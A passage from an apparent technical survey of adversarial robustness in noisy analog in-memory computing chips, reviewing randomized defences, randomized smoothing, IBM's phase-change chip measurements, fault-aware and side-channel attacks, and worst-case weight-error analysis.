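| Adjusted, majority vote over many runs | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as 100% minus the attack's success rate (the last column). By that measure the noise helps, though less as the classifier recovers its accuracy. But the noise lowers adversarial accuracy from 69.1% to 60.9%, so here too the attack's success rate falls only because many fragile answers were already wrong before the attack.

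Their experiments on photographs showed the same trade-off. Before they trained a network on BaRT's transformed images, the defence stopped many attacks but lowered accuracy. After training, accuracy on ordinary images rose above 90% and the attack succeeded on nearly every image. Adding Gaussian noise to the images gave a similar but weaker pattern. If this carries over to noise inside a chip, training a network to tolerate the chip's noise should reduce the protection that the noise gives.

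### Can a random classifier beat every deterministic one?

In theory, randomness can make a classifier more robust to adversarial attacks. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to change the inputs. They prove that if neither side uses randomness, the game has no stable outcome, because some attack beats any classifier the defender picks, and some other classifier beats that attack. They also show that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of two classifiers, with one chosen at random for each input, has a lower worst-case error.

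The proof assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing inputs, doesn't use randomness and faces the classifier once. It also requires the second classifier to be the best response to the optimal attack on the first. Adding random noise to one set of weights produces a mixture of classifiers too, since each draw gives a slightly different one, but nothing ensures that some of them resist the attacks that fool others.

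Pinot and colleagues built such a mixture for CIFAR-10 by training one network adversarially and a second one on adversarial examples for the first. Under PGD at 8/255 averaged over the two networks, the mixture was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On ordinary images, it was 80% accurate, compared with 83%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the attack failed because it averaged the gradients. Suppose an ensemble picks at random between two linear classifiers with perpendicular boundaries, each 0.9 from the image, and an attacker can move the image by 1. Moving straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools the ensemble half the time. The averaged gradient points between the two directions, so the image moves only 0.71 towards each boundary and fools neither classifier.

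Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the average accuracy. The table gives the percentage accuracy of adversarially trained networks and of mixtures built with Pinot and colleagues' method.

| Images and budget | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture, averaged PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
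| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under the better attack, the mixture was less robust than its first network alone. Restarting averaged PGD from ten random points, which normally strengthens an attack, made this one slightly weaker on CIFAR-10, leaving 62.95% accuracy. The restarts found images with a higher average loss, but this did not lead to more mistakes.

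These results contradict the practical claim but not the theorem, which says only that a better mixture exists. For noisy hardware, they matter mainly when the noise is strong enough for different draws to need different attacks, because averaged PGD can then overestimate the chip's robustness. If all draws of the chip's noise share roughly the same gradient, averaging gives the attack a good direction.

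Later theoretical work examines when randomness helps. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) proves robustness guarantees for a general class of random classifiers that includes random neural networks. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows how to replace a classifier that adds random noise to its input with a deterministic one that uses enough noise patterns fixed in advance, and proves that with high probability the two perform similarly under attack. This agrees with DiffPure's recovery after three patterns. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies a related problem, in which people change their own data to get a better decision. It gives conditions under which the best random classifier beats the best deterministic one, and notes that regulations may limit random decisions.

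### A guarantee from noise

Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove that no attack within a certain distance can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the answer that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

g(x) = argmax_c P[ f(x + η) = c ], where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

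The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every input value gets its own independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every change to x whose length is less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, and R is 0.32.

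The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with the measured probabilities. With two classes, this is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change δ. Against it, the change lowers the probability of the right answer from p_A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. In the example, a change of length 0.2 lowers the probability from 0.9 to at least 0.68, and it reaches 0.5 only at 0.32. Since no classifier with the same probabilities can do worse, the guarantee holds for any network, without any knowledge of its structure. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives this as the reason that the method applies to any classifier without modification.

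The radius R, unlike ε, limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value). Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a change of length 55.4ε. A radius of 0.32 therefore covers every attack with a budget of up to about 1.5/255, but not every attack at 2/255.

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier gave a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of test images, and its accuracy on ordinary images was 67%. At a radius of 2, these figures were 19% and 57%. More noise increases the possible radius but hides more of the image. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) identifies this as the method's main problem for anything more complicated than a linear classifier, since noise strong enough to remove the adversarial examples also causes many errors. Adversarial training, the main alternative, avoids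 this problem but protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from many runs. For the guarantee, they used 100,000 runs per image, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card for an ImageNet image, and allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was wrong. Even if every run gives the same answer, the number of runs limits the radius. By their formula, it is at most 1.5σ with 100 runs and about 3.8σ with 100,000. A prediction without a guarantee needs only about 100 runs, but with so few the classifier gave no answer on 12% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.25.

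### What a chip would need

The theorem allows f itself to be random, so an engineer could add Gaussian noise to each image digitally, run the noisy copies through an analog chip and use the same formula. The chip would make the runs fast and efficient, but its own noise would add nothing to the guarantee and might weaken it. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) notes that the guarantee is stronger when the network answers more consistently under the Gaussian noise. If the chip's errors lowered p_A from 0.9 to 0.8 in the example and raised p_B to 0.2, R would fall from 0.32 to 0.21.

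Using the chip's own noise in place of the added noise is harder, because the noise must have a known distribution that does not depend on the image. In a crossbar, the amplifier noise n_out comes closest. Suppose it is Gaussian with standard deviation s in every column of the first layer, and let k be the largest factor by which that layer's weights can lengthen any change to the input. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s/k on every input value would then produce no more variance at the layer's output, in any direction, than the amplifiers do. The amplifier noise is therefore equivalent to input noise with σ = s/k plus some extra noise, and the theorem applies with that σ.

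The resulting guarantee is likely to be small. With s = 0.1 and k = 4, σ is 0.025 for image values from 0 to 1. Even at p_A = 0.9, the radius is only 0.032, which covers a budget of about 0.15/255 on CIFAR-10. A useful guarantee would need noise many times larger, but engineers work to reduce noise in that part of the chip.

Read noise doesn't meet the condition, because a dark image gets less of it than a bright one. An attacker who changes the image therefore also changes the noise. In the first layer, this invalidates the simple argument above. Read noise in later layers doesn't invalidate it, because those layers receive only the first layer's noisy output and the theorem treats everything after that noise as part of f.

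*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related guarantee for noise at an intermediate layer. The guarantee is based on differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a random output can reveal about its input. It suits chips better because their noise arises inside the network, but it still requires a known noise distribution and a limit on how much a small change to the image can alter that layer's values.

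The runs must also be independent and come from the same distribution. Over 100,000 runs, drift and slow 1/f noise could violate both conditions, so an engineer would have to check the chip's noise throughout the measurement. The Yale, Purdue and IBM studies report the results of particular attacks but give no guaranteed radius for their hardware. The Yale and Purdue crossbars could not have provided such a radius from their own noise, because their simulated errors were fixed from run to run.

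## Measurements on a phase-change memory chip

The Yale and Purdue results came from simulated crossbars. Lammie and colleagues at IBM Research in Switzerland were the first to test the idea on a physical analog chip, in a paper published in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. Their November 2024 preprint lists accuracies on ordinary images in tables but shows most attack success rates as curves, so its main findings are more about which platform is harder to fool than by how much.

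### One network on five platforms

The chip is the 64-core phase-change design described earlier, which IBM calls the HERMES Project Chip. Each cell stores one weight in four devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, divided the chip's errors into two parts. They sent 2,048 random inputs to each core and calculated the weight matrix Ŵ that best explained the measured outputs. If W is the intended matrix and y the measured output, the total error is

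y − Wx = (Ŵ − W)x + (y − Ŵx)

The term (Ŵ − W)x comes mainly from wrongly programmed weights. The remainder, y − Ŵx, is the error that a change of weights can't explain, including read noise, IR drop and converter errors. When the chip stored each weight in a single device, programming error made up nearly all of the total error. With two devices per weight, programming error shrank and the remainder became noticeable. Much of this chip's error is therefore fixed, and fresh noise is only part of the rest.

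Lammie and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 in exact software. They then retrained it with simulated hardware errors and ran the two sets of weights on five platforms:

| Platform | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attacks computed on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact software, original weights | 88.42% | The same software |
| Exact software, retrained weights | 87.80% | The same software |
| Simulated digital accelerator, 4-bit weights | 86.56% | The same accelerator |
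| Statistical model of the chip | 84.85% | The chip model |
| The chip | 84.31% | The chip model; in a separate test, the chip itself |

The digital accelerator is a sensible comparison because its 4-bit weights are close to the chip's effective precision.

Each platform was attacked with PGD, the Square Attack and OnePixel, which in this study could change several pixels. The original software was the most vulnerable, followed by the retrained software and then the digital accelerator. The chip had the lowest attack success rates under all three attacks. The chip model's results agreed well with the chip's.

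The software and digital platforms are deterministic, so their robustness gains from retraining and from 4-bit weights do not come from randomness during inference. The chip's network had also benefited from hardware-aware training, so the fairest measure of what the analog hardware adds is the gap between the chip and the retrained software or the digital accelerator. That gap is smaller than the one between the chip and the original network.

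The attackers computed each attack on the first four platforms using the platform itself, but for the chip they used a model with its own random errors, so some gradient mismatch remained.

### Success rates along a diagonal

Each attack has one setting for effort, such as the number of PGD steps, and one for size, such as the perturbation budget. A complete result for one platform is a surface that gives the success rate for every pair of settings. Lammie and colleagues plot this surface for the chip. To compare platforms, they follow a straight line from the corner where both settings are lowest to the corner where both are highest, and plot the success rate along it:

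S(t) = ASR( k(t), ε(t) ), for t from 0 to 1

Here k is the number of steps, ε is the budget, and both rise with t. Lammie and colleagues take this curve to indicate average behaviour over the surface. They inspected the attacked images and set the upper limits to exclude settings that changed an image's true class.

The curve leaves out most combinations of perturbation budget and step count. If the budgets ran from 1/255 to 8/255 and the steps from 1 to 50, the curve would pair 1/255 with one step and 8/255 with 50 steps, but never 1/255 with 50 steps. A real attacker with a small budget could use that combination, since they have no reason to stop after one step.

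This matters more for a noisy chip than for exact software, because extra steps help to average out the noise. If the noisy gradient for an input value has the correct sign in 69% of runs, the value has an 82% chance of having moved in the right direction overall after 5 small steps, and about a 98% chance after 25. The diagonal pairs small budgets with few steps, so at those budgets the attack has too few steps to overcome the noise. Part of the gap between the chip and the deterministic platforms could close if every budget got the maximum number of steps.

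*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared many software defences and found that the ranking of two defences against the same attack can change with the attack's budget or number of steps. It therefore recommends publishing full robustness curves.

The step size raises a similar problem. Lammie and colleagues used an attack library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and left every other setting at its default. In the library's current documentation, PGD has a default step size of 0.1 and no option to average the gradient over several runs. One of the preprint's PGD settings has two steps and a budget of 2. If that means 2/255, and the older version of the library had the same default, each step was almost 13 times as large as the budget. Every step would then move each input value to one edge of its allowed range. The final image would depend only on the signs of the last gradient,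 and earlier steps couldn't correct a wrong sign. If the budget was in the same units as the step size, two steps could use only a tenth of it.

An oversized step weakens attacks on noisy networks more than attacks on deterministic ones. To break several random defences without averaging, Gao and colleagues usually had to reduce the step size or take more steps.

The success rate itself can slightly exaggerate the chip's advantage, because the chip gets 4.11 points fewer ordinary images right than the original software. The table shows the largest possible effect, which occurs if the attack would have flipped every one of those lost images anyway:

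| Success rate in software | Success rate on the chip, same surviving images | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | 84.3% | 0.7 points |
| 30.0% | 26.6% | 3.4 points |
| 4.6% | 0% | 4.6 points |

The artefact is at most 4.6 points, and it is small for strong attacks. A wider gap between the two curves needs another explanation.

### Which errors protect the network

Lammie and colleagues used the chip model to find out which errors were responsible. They tested four types of random error, each with the others switched off: fixed weight errors, fresh weight noise, fixed output errors and fresh output noise.

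A large error of one kind would have more effect than a small error of another, so the researchers used an automatic search with 100 trials to adjust each error until it reduced the network's accuracy by the same amount on average. The table shows the resulting standard deviations. Weight and output values are on different scales.

| Accuracy lost | Fixed weight error | Fresh weight noise | Fixed output error | Fresh output noise |
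|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.084 | 0.076 | 0.279 | 0.285 |
| 2.5% | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.351 | 0.349 |
| 5% | 0.123 | 0.125 | 0.389 | 0.410 |
| 10% | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| 20% | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.631 | 0.665 |

At an accuracy loss of 5%, output noise protected the network more than weight noise did. The chip and its complete model fell between the two. When Lammie and colleagues mixed the two kinds of noise in different proportions, keeping the accuracy loss at about 5%, the success rate of PGD attacks rose roughly in line with the share of weight noise.

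Lammie and colleagues suggest that output noise contributes more to robustness than weight noise because it doesn't depend on the input, and they conclude that the location of the noise has negligible influence. Their experiment can't separate the effects of input dependence and location, because all of the weight errors and none of the output errors depended on the input. Separating them would require output noise that grows with the signal or weight noise that doesn't.

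One possible mechanism is that output noise switches on units that should be off, which changes both the result and the gradient. This could happen because a column whose inputs are almost all zero gets hardly any weight noise but the full amount of output noise. Lammie and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

### Fixed errors protected as much as fresh ones

Lammie and colleagues also found that PGD had the same success rate whether errors were fixed or drawn anew on each run. This is the study's most informative result, because the usual explanation for the chip's robustness is that its behaviour changes from run to run, and fixed errors can't cause such changes.

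Some of the agreement follows from arithmetic. Let c(x, ξ) be 1 if the network classifies image x correctly with errors ξ, and 0 if it doesn't. The expected accuracy is the average of c over all images and all possible errors, so it is the same whether ξ stays fixed for the whole test set or is redrawn for each batch of images. The spread between repetitions is larger with fixed errors, because one unlucky draw affects the whole test set, whereas the effects of fresh draws partly cancel out. Lammie and colleagues found this pattern over 1,000 repetitions. Fixed and fresh errors gave the same average accuracy at nearly equal noise levels, and the spread was larger for fixed errors.

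Lammie and colleagues drew fixed errors once and repeated each evaluation ten times, but they don't specify whether the attack and the evaluation used the same draw. Without that detail, it is unclear whether the same arithmetic explains the equal success rates.

| | Attack uses the same errors as the evaluation | Attack uses different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed errors | The attacker has the exact gradient of a deterministic network | A transferred attack, as if from one chip to another |
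| Fresh noise | Impossible, since nobody knows the next draw | The normal situation |

If the draws differed, both experiments measured how well an image computed with one set of errors works against another set. Almost equal success rates would then be expected whether or not randomness helps as a defence, so the result is not evidence either way. On a real chip with fixed errors, an attacker could remove the mismatch between the two sets by measuring the chip's errors.

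If the draws were the same, the attacker knew the fixed errors exactly and still did no better than against fresh noise. Run-to-run variation would then add no measurable robustness, and the gain would have to come from how the errors changed the network or made its gradients less useful.

Both readings weaken the idea that the chip is hard to fool because it behaves differently each time. A simulation could settle the question by computing the attack on one frozen set of errors, then testing it on that set and on new ones. Carlini and colleagues similarly suggest following their fixed-randomness test by gradually turning the randomness back on and checking that the success rate begins to fall.

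### Attacks with the chip in the loop

For the main comparison, Lammie and colleagues used a model of the chip to compute all attacks on it. In a separate experiment, they gave the attacker full access to the chip itself. Their PGD attack, like the Purdue one, ran the forward pass on the chip and computed the gradient with a backward pass in exact software. At each step, they recorded the inputs to every layer and the final output scores, and inserted them into a software copy of the network.

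The Purdue attack had used the weights from the file for the backward pass. Lammie and colleagues instead sent 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and estimated its actual weights by solving

Ĝ = argmin_G Σ_b ‖G x_b − ỹ_b‖₂

where x_b is the b-th random input and ỹ_b the output that the chip returned. Each output of a crossbar depends on 256 weights, so 2,000 multiplications supply about eight equations for every unknown. The fit therefore averages out much of the read noise and recovers the programming errors. The estimate still misses errors that no set of weights can describe, such as converter non-linearity.

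The procedure is slow because each step needs the result of the previous one, so the chip can't process the steps in parallel. Its conductances drift in the meantime, but the attacker can re-estimate the weights to compensate. Lammie and colleagues limited the experiment to 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. They also ran OnePixel on the chip, an attack that needs only the output scores.

Attacks computed on the chip were more effective against it than attacks computed on the chip model. This is the expected order, and the opposite of the Yale results. Even under attacks computed on the chip, it was harder to fool than the digital accelerator was under attacks computed on the accelerator.

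The accelerator is a demanding benchmark because it was more robust than either software network. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 2.25 points higher than the chip's. The sample had 1,000 images, of which the chip classified roughly 840 correctly, so an attack success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Lammie and colleagues used the same images throughout, which makes comparisons between platforms more reliable than this figure suggests. Their error bars show the spread over ten repetitions, which reflects the chip's noise but not the choice of images.

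### What a single noisy run leaves untested

The preprint describes one forward run per attack step and no averaging over the noise. Estimating the weights removes part of the noise's effect, since the backward pass uses values fitted to 2,000 multiplications. But the recorded layer inputs and output scores still come from a single run, so noise can make the software copy treat a unit as active when it is normally off.

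An attacker could reduce this noise by averaging the gradients of 16 runs at each step. This would lengthen the attack by much less than a factor of 16, because the chip's software can process several inputs at once in different groups of layers. Successive steps of PGD can't overlap in this way, since each depends on the result of the one before, but the 16 runs of the same image within a step can.

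The evaluation doesn't show how much an attacker could gain by trying again, either. Lammie and colleagues ran it ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the success rate. If every attacked image fooled the chip in 60% of runs, the mean would be 60%, but almost every image would succeed within ten attempts. If 60% of the images always succeeded and the rest never did, the mean would be the same, but repeated attempts would gain nothing. The ten runs could distinguish between these cases if the researchers recorded the result for each image.

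Noise can also interfere with the searches used by the Square and OnePixel attacks, which Lammie and colleagues included to rule out gradient masking. If OnePixel stores a candidate's score from an earlier run, a candidate that scored well by luck can survive against better ones. Running each candidate several times would reduce this effect but require more queries. A lower success rate for OnePixel on the chip may therefore mean that the chip is harder to fool or that the search was less efficient.

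The experiment shows that the chip resists an ordinary PGD attack by someone with extensive access to the hardware. It is still unknown how much of that resistance would survive an attack designed for a noisy network.

### Larger networks in simulation

The chip can hold about 4.2 million weights, so Lammie and colleagues tested larger networks on the chip model. One was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, roughly 30 times the chip's capacity. They trained it on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

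They also simulated WRN-50-2, a large image classifier, on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species. The table gives the percentage accuracy of both networks on ordinary inputs.

| Platform | RoBERTa, MNLI | WRN-50-2, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Exact software, original weights | 86.20 | 60.09 |
| Exact software, retrained weights | 85.72 | 59.31 |
| Digital accelerator, 4-bit weights | 82.69 | 58.27 |
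| Chip model | 81.96 | 57.66 |

On iNaturalist, as on CIFAR-10, PGD, Square and OnePixel attacks succeeded least often against the chip model. Its accuracy was 2.43 points lower than that of the original software model and 0.61 points lower than that of the digital accelerator.

Attacks on text need a different method because words can't change by a small amount. Lammie and colleagues used GBDA, which searches for a probability distribution over replacement words and penalises replacements that change the meaning too much. The chip model was again more robust than the other platforms over a range of penalty strengths and numbers of attack steps.

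Some of the attacked sentences no longer mean what the originals did. One question, about seeing historic sights and touring museums and galleries, became "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional, movie?" The correct answer was that the original implied a second question about visiting historic places, museums and galleries. A reader could reasonably answer differently for the altered version, so an error on it is poor evidence that the attack fooled the model. The automatic similarity score for this pair was 0.89, although the altered question had lost most of its meaning. The success rates for text therefore mix real errors with cases where the right answer may have changed.

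Both simulations extend the claim to larger networks and to language, but they share the limits of the CIFAR-10 study. The attacks were generated and evaluated on the chip model, without averaging over the noise. The model agreed with the chip on a small image classifier, but it may not agree on a network 30 times too large for the chip.

### Drift costs accuracy and adds protection

The conductance of a phase-change device falls over time approximately as

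G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where G(t₀) is the conductance at an initial time t₀ and ν is the drift exponent. The exponent differs between devices. Suppose that two devices start with the same conductance, measured 20 seconds after programming, and have exponents of 0.04 and 0.06. After a week, the first conducts about 23% more than the second.

Lammie and colleagues simulated the effect on the CIFAR-10 network:

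| Time after programming | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| Start | 87.06% ± 0.28 |
| One day | 83.71% ± 0.52 |
| One week | 80.87% ± 0.62 |

The attacks' success rates tended to fall as the chip model aged, with the largest change during the first day. Lammie and colleagues present this as evidence that the protection lasts, but the network also lost 6.19 points of accuracy in a week. Its starting accuracy was about two points higher than the 84.85% they give for the chip model in the main experiments, so the drift results aren't directly comparable with the rest.

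Drift gives the same trade-off as the noise-source study, where larger errors lowered both accuracy and the attack success rate. Reprogramming the chip to restore its accuracy would presumably also remove the extra protection.

### The case for the chip

Like the Yale and Purdue groups, Lammie and colleagues argue that the protection adds no overhead, and they add that engineers already retrain networks to cope with analog noise. This argument holds for someone who has already decided on analog hardware for its efficiency, but someone choosing between the analog chip and the digital accelerator would have to accept 2.25 points less accuracy on CIFAR-10 to get the protection.

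Lammie and colleagues also argue that an adversarial image computed with one analog chip in the loop is useless for attacking many chips at once. The image depends on that chip's particular errors, and the attacker needs detailed measurements to compute it. Digital accelerators of a given type all compute the same results, so one adversarial image works on all of them.

The results suggest that some adversarial images transfer between chips. The chip model draws its programming errors at random, so it represents a typical chip and not the specific one in the laboratory. Images computed on the model were still about as successful on the real chip as on the model. An attacker with a good statistical description of the product could therefore prepare images without measuring each unit, although attacks computed on the target chip worked better. The experiment used only one chip, so it did not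 directly test transfer from one chip to another.

Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as devices and circuits improve. They had already programmed their chip with one such improvement, a method from *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores* (Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2023). The method adjusts the conductances to minimise the error of whole multiplications on random inputs, instead of correcting each cell separately. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-9 on two phase-change cores by 1.26%.

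A more accurate chip may give little protection. Le Gallo and colleagues had earlier run a different ResNet on the HERMES chip at 92.81% accuracy, 0.86 points below its 93.67% in software. The network in the adversarial study lost 4.11 points. In simulations with weight noise alone, Lammie and colleagues found that noise levels that lowered accuracy by 1% or 2.5%, which they call more realistic, gave much less protection than the chip did. To match the chip's robustness, the weight noise needed a standard deviation of at least 0.125, the level that lowered accuracy by about 5%.

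Lammie and colleagues propose that designers could keep some noise on purpose, or add it to other kinds of accelerator. Output noise would be the natural choice because it gave the most protection for a given loss of accuracy. But noise added on purpose is no longer just a by-product of the hardware, so it has to be compared with software defences, including against attackers who average over the noise.

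## Attacks that use knowledge of the chip

A chip with fixed errors can have adversarial examples that its software version lacks. An attacker who knows the errors can search for these examples, so errors that weaken a transferred attack can also help an informed attacker. In 2021, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented such an attack, VADER, on resistive memory (RRAM), which stores each value as the electrical resistance of a cell. *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes it more fully.

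### Aiming at the difference between chip and software

Lv and colleagues consider cells that are stuck at one resistance and cells that return a slightly different value from the programmed one. Their attacker has the network's weights and also knows which cells deviate and by how much, which existing memory tests can reveal. The attacker can then compute one gradient for the exact network and another for the network on the chip. VADER starts from an ordinary PGD image and alters up to ten more pixels, chosen where the difference between the two gradients is largest:

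d = g_chip − g_software

The invented four-input network from earlier has g_software = (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.05) and g_chip = (0.8, −0.5, −0.1, 0.02), so d = g_chip − g_software = (−0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.03). The third input has the largest difference, although its value is small in both gradients. Lowering that input by ε raises the chip's loss by 0.1ε and lowers the software's loss by the same amount. Images made this way tend to fool only the chip. In a network for MNIST digits, VADER images produced nearly the same values as clean images in the software's last pooling layer, but visibly different ones on the simulated chip. A developer who checked such an image on the software network might find nothing wrong.

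The tests used a small classifier for MNIST and a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, both with adversarial training. VADER fooled the simulated chip on nearly 100% of images, while the networks resisted PGD much better. VADER had a larger perturbation budget, because it alters ten extra pixels in the PGD image. PGD*, a fairer control, also alters extra pixels but chooses them with the software gradient. It did only slightly better than PGD, so most of VADER's advantage came from knowing the chip's faults.

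d may not be the best way to use this knowledge. The chip's loss rises fastest along g_chip, and changing all four inputs in the example by the signs of d would lower the loss by 0.22ε. Lv and colleagues argue that g_chip is too similar to g_software to pick out the sensitive pixels, but they report no run that chose the ten pixels with g_chip. Their success rate also counts images that the chip misclassifies without an attack, about 9% of the CIFAR-10 images.

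They also compared each network's accuracy in software and on the simulated chip, in percent:

| Network | Platform | Ordinary images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | Software | 98.70 | 88.85 |
| MNIST classifier | Simulated chip | 98.83 | 87.67 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Software | 85.11 | 49.68 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Simulated chip | 91.13 | 30.90 |

Lv and colleagues conclude that the hardware's variations impair robustness. But the networks for the chip had extra training to tolerate its faults, and the CIFAR-10 network became 6 points more accurate on ordinary images, which hardware errors alone are unlikely to cause. The extra training may have undone part of the adversarial training, which would explain much of the 19-point drop under attack.

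### How much the type of fault matters

*Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator* (2022) tested the same approach with more detailed fault models on an adversarially trained MNIST network, using 500 test images and 20 random fault patterns per setting. With VADER's original fault model, in which a faulty weight takes the largest positive or negative value in its layer, the network was still 60.5% accurate under attack. The researchers point out that the earlier work had also put faults in the network's biases (constants added to each sum) and that the training differed.

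The improved attack spreads the change over 20 pixels, tries several smaller limits and keeps whichever works. The average total change per image stayed about the same or fell slightly. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent.

| Hardware error that the attacker knows | Ten extra pixels | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty weights at the layer's extreme values | 60.5 | 40.6 |
| One stuck cell in the pair that stores a weight | 64.1 | 48.2 |
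| Small random variation in every cell | 46.4 | 38.0 |
| Weights reduced to 3 bits | 67.2 | 56.2 |

Storing each weight in a pair of cells helped the defender slightly, because some stuck cells don't change the weight. For example, if one cell holds a positive weight and the other is meant to stay near zero, the second cell can stick at its minimum without affecting the weight.

Small variations in every cell were more useful to the attacker than a few stuck cells, but they take longer to measure. Faults in the first two layers, which hold less than 1% of the weights, helped the attacker almost as much as faults throughout the network. The attack became weaker if the whole chip had faults and the attacker knew only some of them. The Texas and Kansas researchers note that a manufacturer could destroy the port for reading out conductances, but then nobody could update the network.

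Both studies simulated the hardware and gave the attacker exact knowledge of the faults. On a real chip, the attacker's measurements would contain noise, and the conductances would drift afterwards.

### What a crossbar's power use reveals

An attacker can also learn about a crossbar without reading its cells. Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, examined what the total current reveals. If row i has a voltage V_i, and each weight uses a positive and a negative device, the total is

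I_total = Σ_i V_i S_i, where S_i = Σ_j (G⁺_ij + G⁻_ij)

With only one row switched on, the total current gives that row's S_i directly. To save power, designers can store each weight in one device of the pair and keep the other near zero, which makes S_i proportional to Σ_j |w_ij|. The attacker then learns how strongly input i influences all the outputs together, but not in which direction. For example, an input with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 to two outputs gives the same S_i as one with −0.5 and 0.3.

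One countermeasure would be to make the two conductances in every pair add up to the same amount. By the formula, every row would then have the same S_i, and an attacker could learn nothing about the weights from the total current. However, the crossbar would use more power.

In Merkel's simulations, the row totals predicted well which inputs matter on average, but less well which inputs matter for a particular image. The table gives the correlation between the row totals and the loss's sensitivity to each input, on test images for two versions of the network.

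| Images | Sensitivity averaged over images | Sensitivity for individual images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 and 0.98 | 0.52 and 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 and 0.91 | 0.26 and 0.33 |

Altering the single pixel with the largest total did more damage than altering a random one. Altering several pixels tended to work less well, because the attacker has to guess a direction for each. With ten pixels, the chance of guessing every direction correctly is 1 in 1,024.

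The power readings were more useful to an attacker who also saw the network's outputs. Merkel trained an imitation of the network to match both its outputs and its power use, then attacked the imitation with FGSM and tested the resulting images on the original. The power readings increased the damage by up to about 20 percentage points on MNIST, but by at most about 6 points on CIFAR-10, where most differences were not statistically significant. On MNIST the benefit disappeared after about 784 queries, one for each input value, because that many independent queries with full output scores are enough to solve for all the weights of a single linear layer.

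Merkel simulated one-layer networks on ideal crossbars. In a deep network, many crossbars may draw current at the same time, and the attacker sets only the first layer's inputs. Merkel names multi-layer networks and imperfect crossbars as the next steps.

### Rare combinations of small errors

An attacker can do great damage by choosing many tiny changes to an image. Many tiny errors in the weights can do the same if their effects happen to add up, but such a combination almost never turns up in random tests.

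Yan, Hu and Shi (2023), in *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, looked for the worst case on chips that use write-verify. In this procedure, the chip programs a device, reads it back and corrects it until its error is below a limit. They searched for the weight errors ΔW that leave the fewest correct answers:

minimise accuracy(W + ΔW), with every error in ΔW below the limit

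This is an adversarial attack on the weights instead of the pixels. In the main setup, each weight could be off by at most 0.03. Suppose a column adds up 512 weights and every input is 1. If all the errors have the maximum size and the same sign, the sum is off by 15.4. If the errors are random and spread evenly within the limit, the sum's error has a standard deviation of about 0.39. Even half of the worst case is almost 20 standard deviations away, so no feasible number of random trials would produce an error that large.

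Yan and colleagues tested four combinations of network and dataset, from a small digit classifier to a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In each, their gradient-based search found a worst-case error rate close to 100%, whereas an earlier search method had only reduced a network to guessing. The worst of 100,000 random chips had a much lower error rate, even though the statistics of the random trials had stabilised long before the last trial. Write-verify can keep the average loss of accuracy below 0.5%, but the same chip design may still permit a chip with disastrous accuracy.

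Such chips are extremely unlikely to occur by chance. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a summary of work by the same group at Notre Dame, therefore recommends a less extreme metric, the k-th percentile performance. With k = 1, it is the accuracy that 99% of chips reach. Both papers report that techniques for improving average accuracy did little for the worst case.

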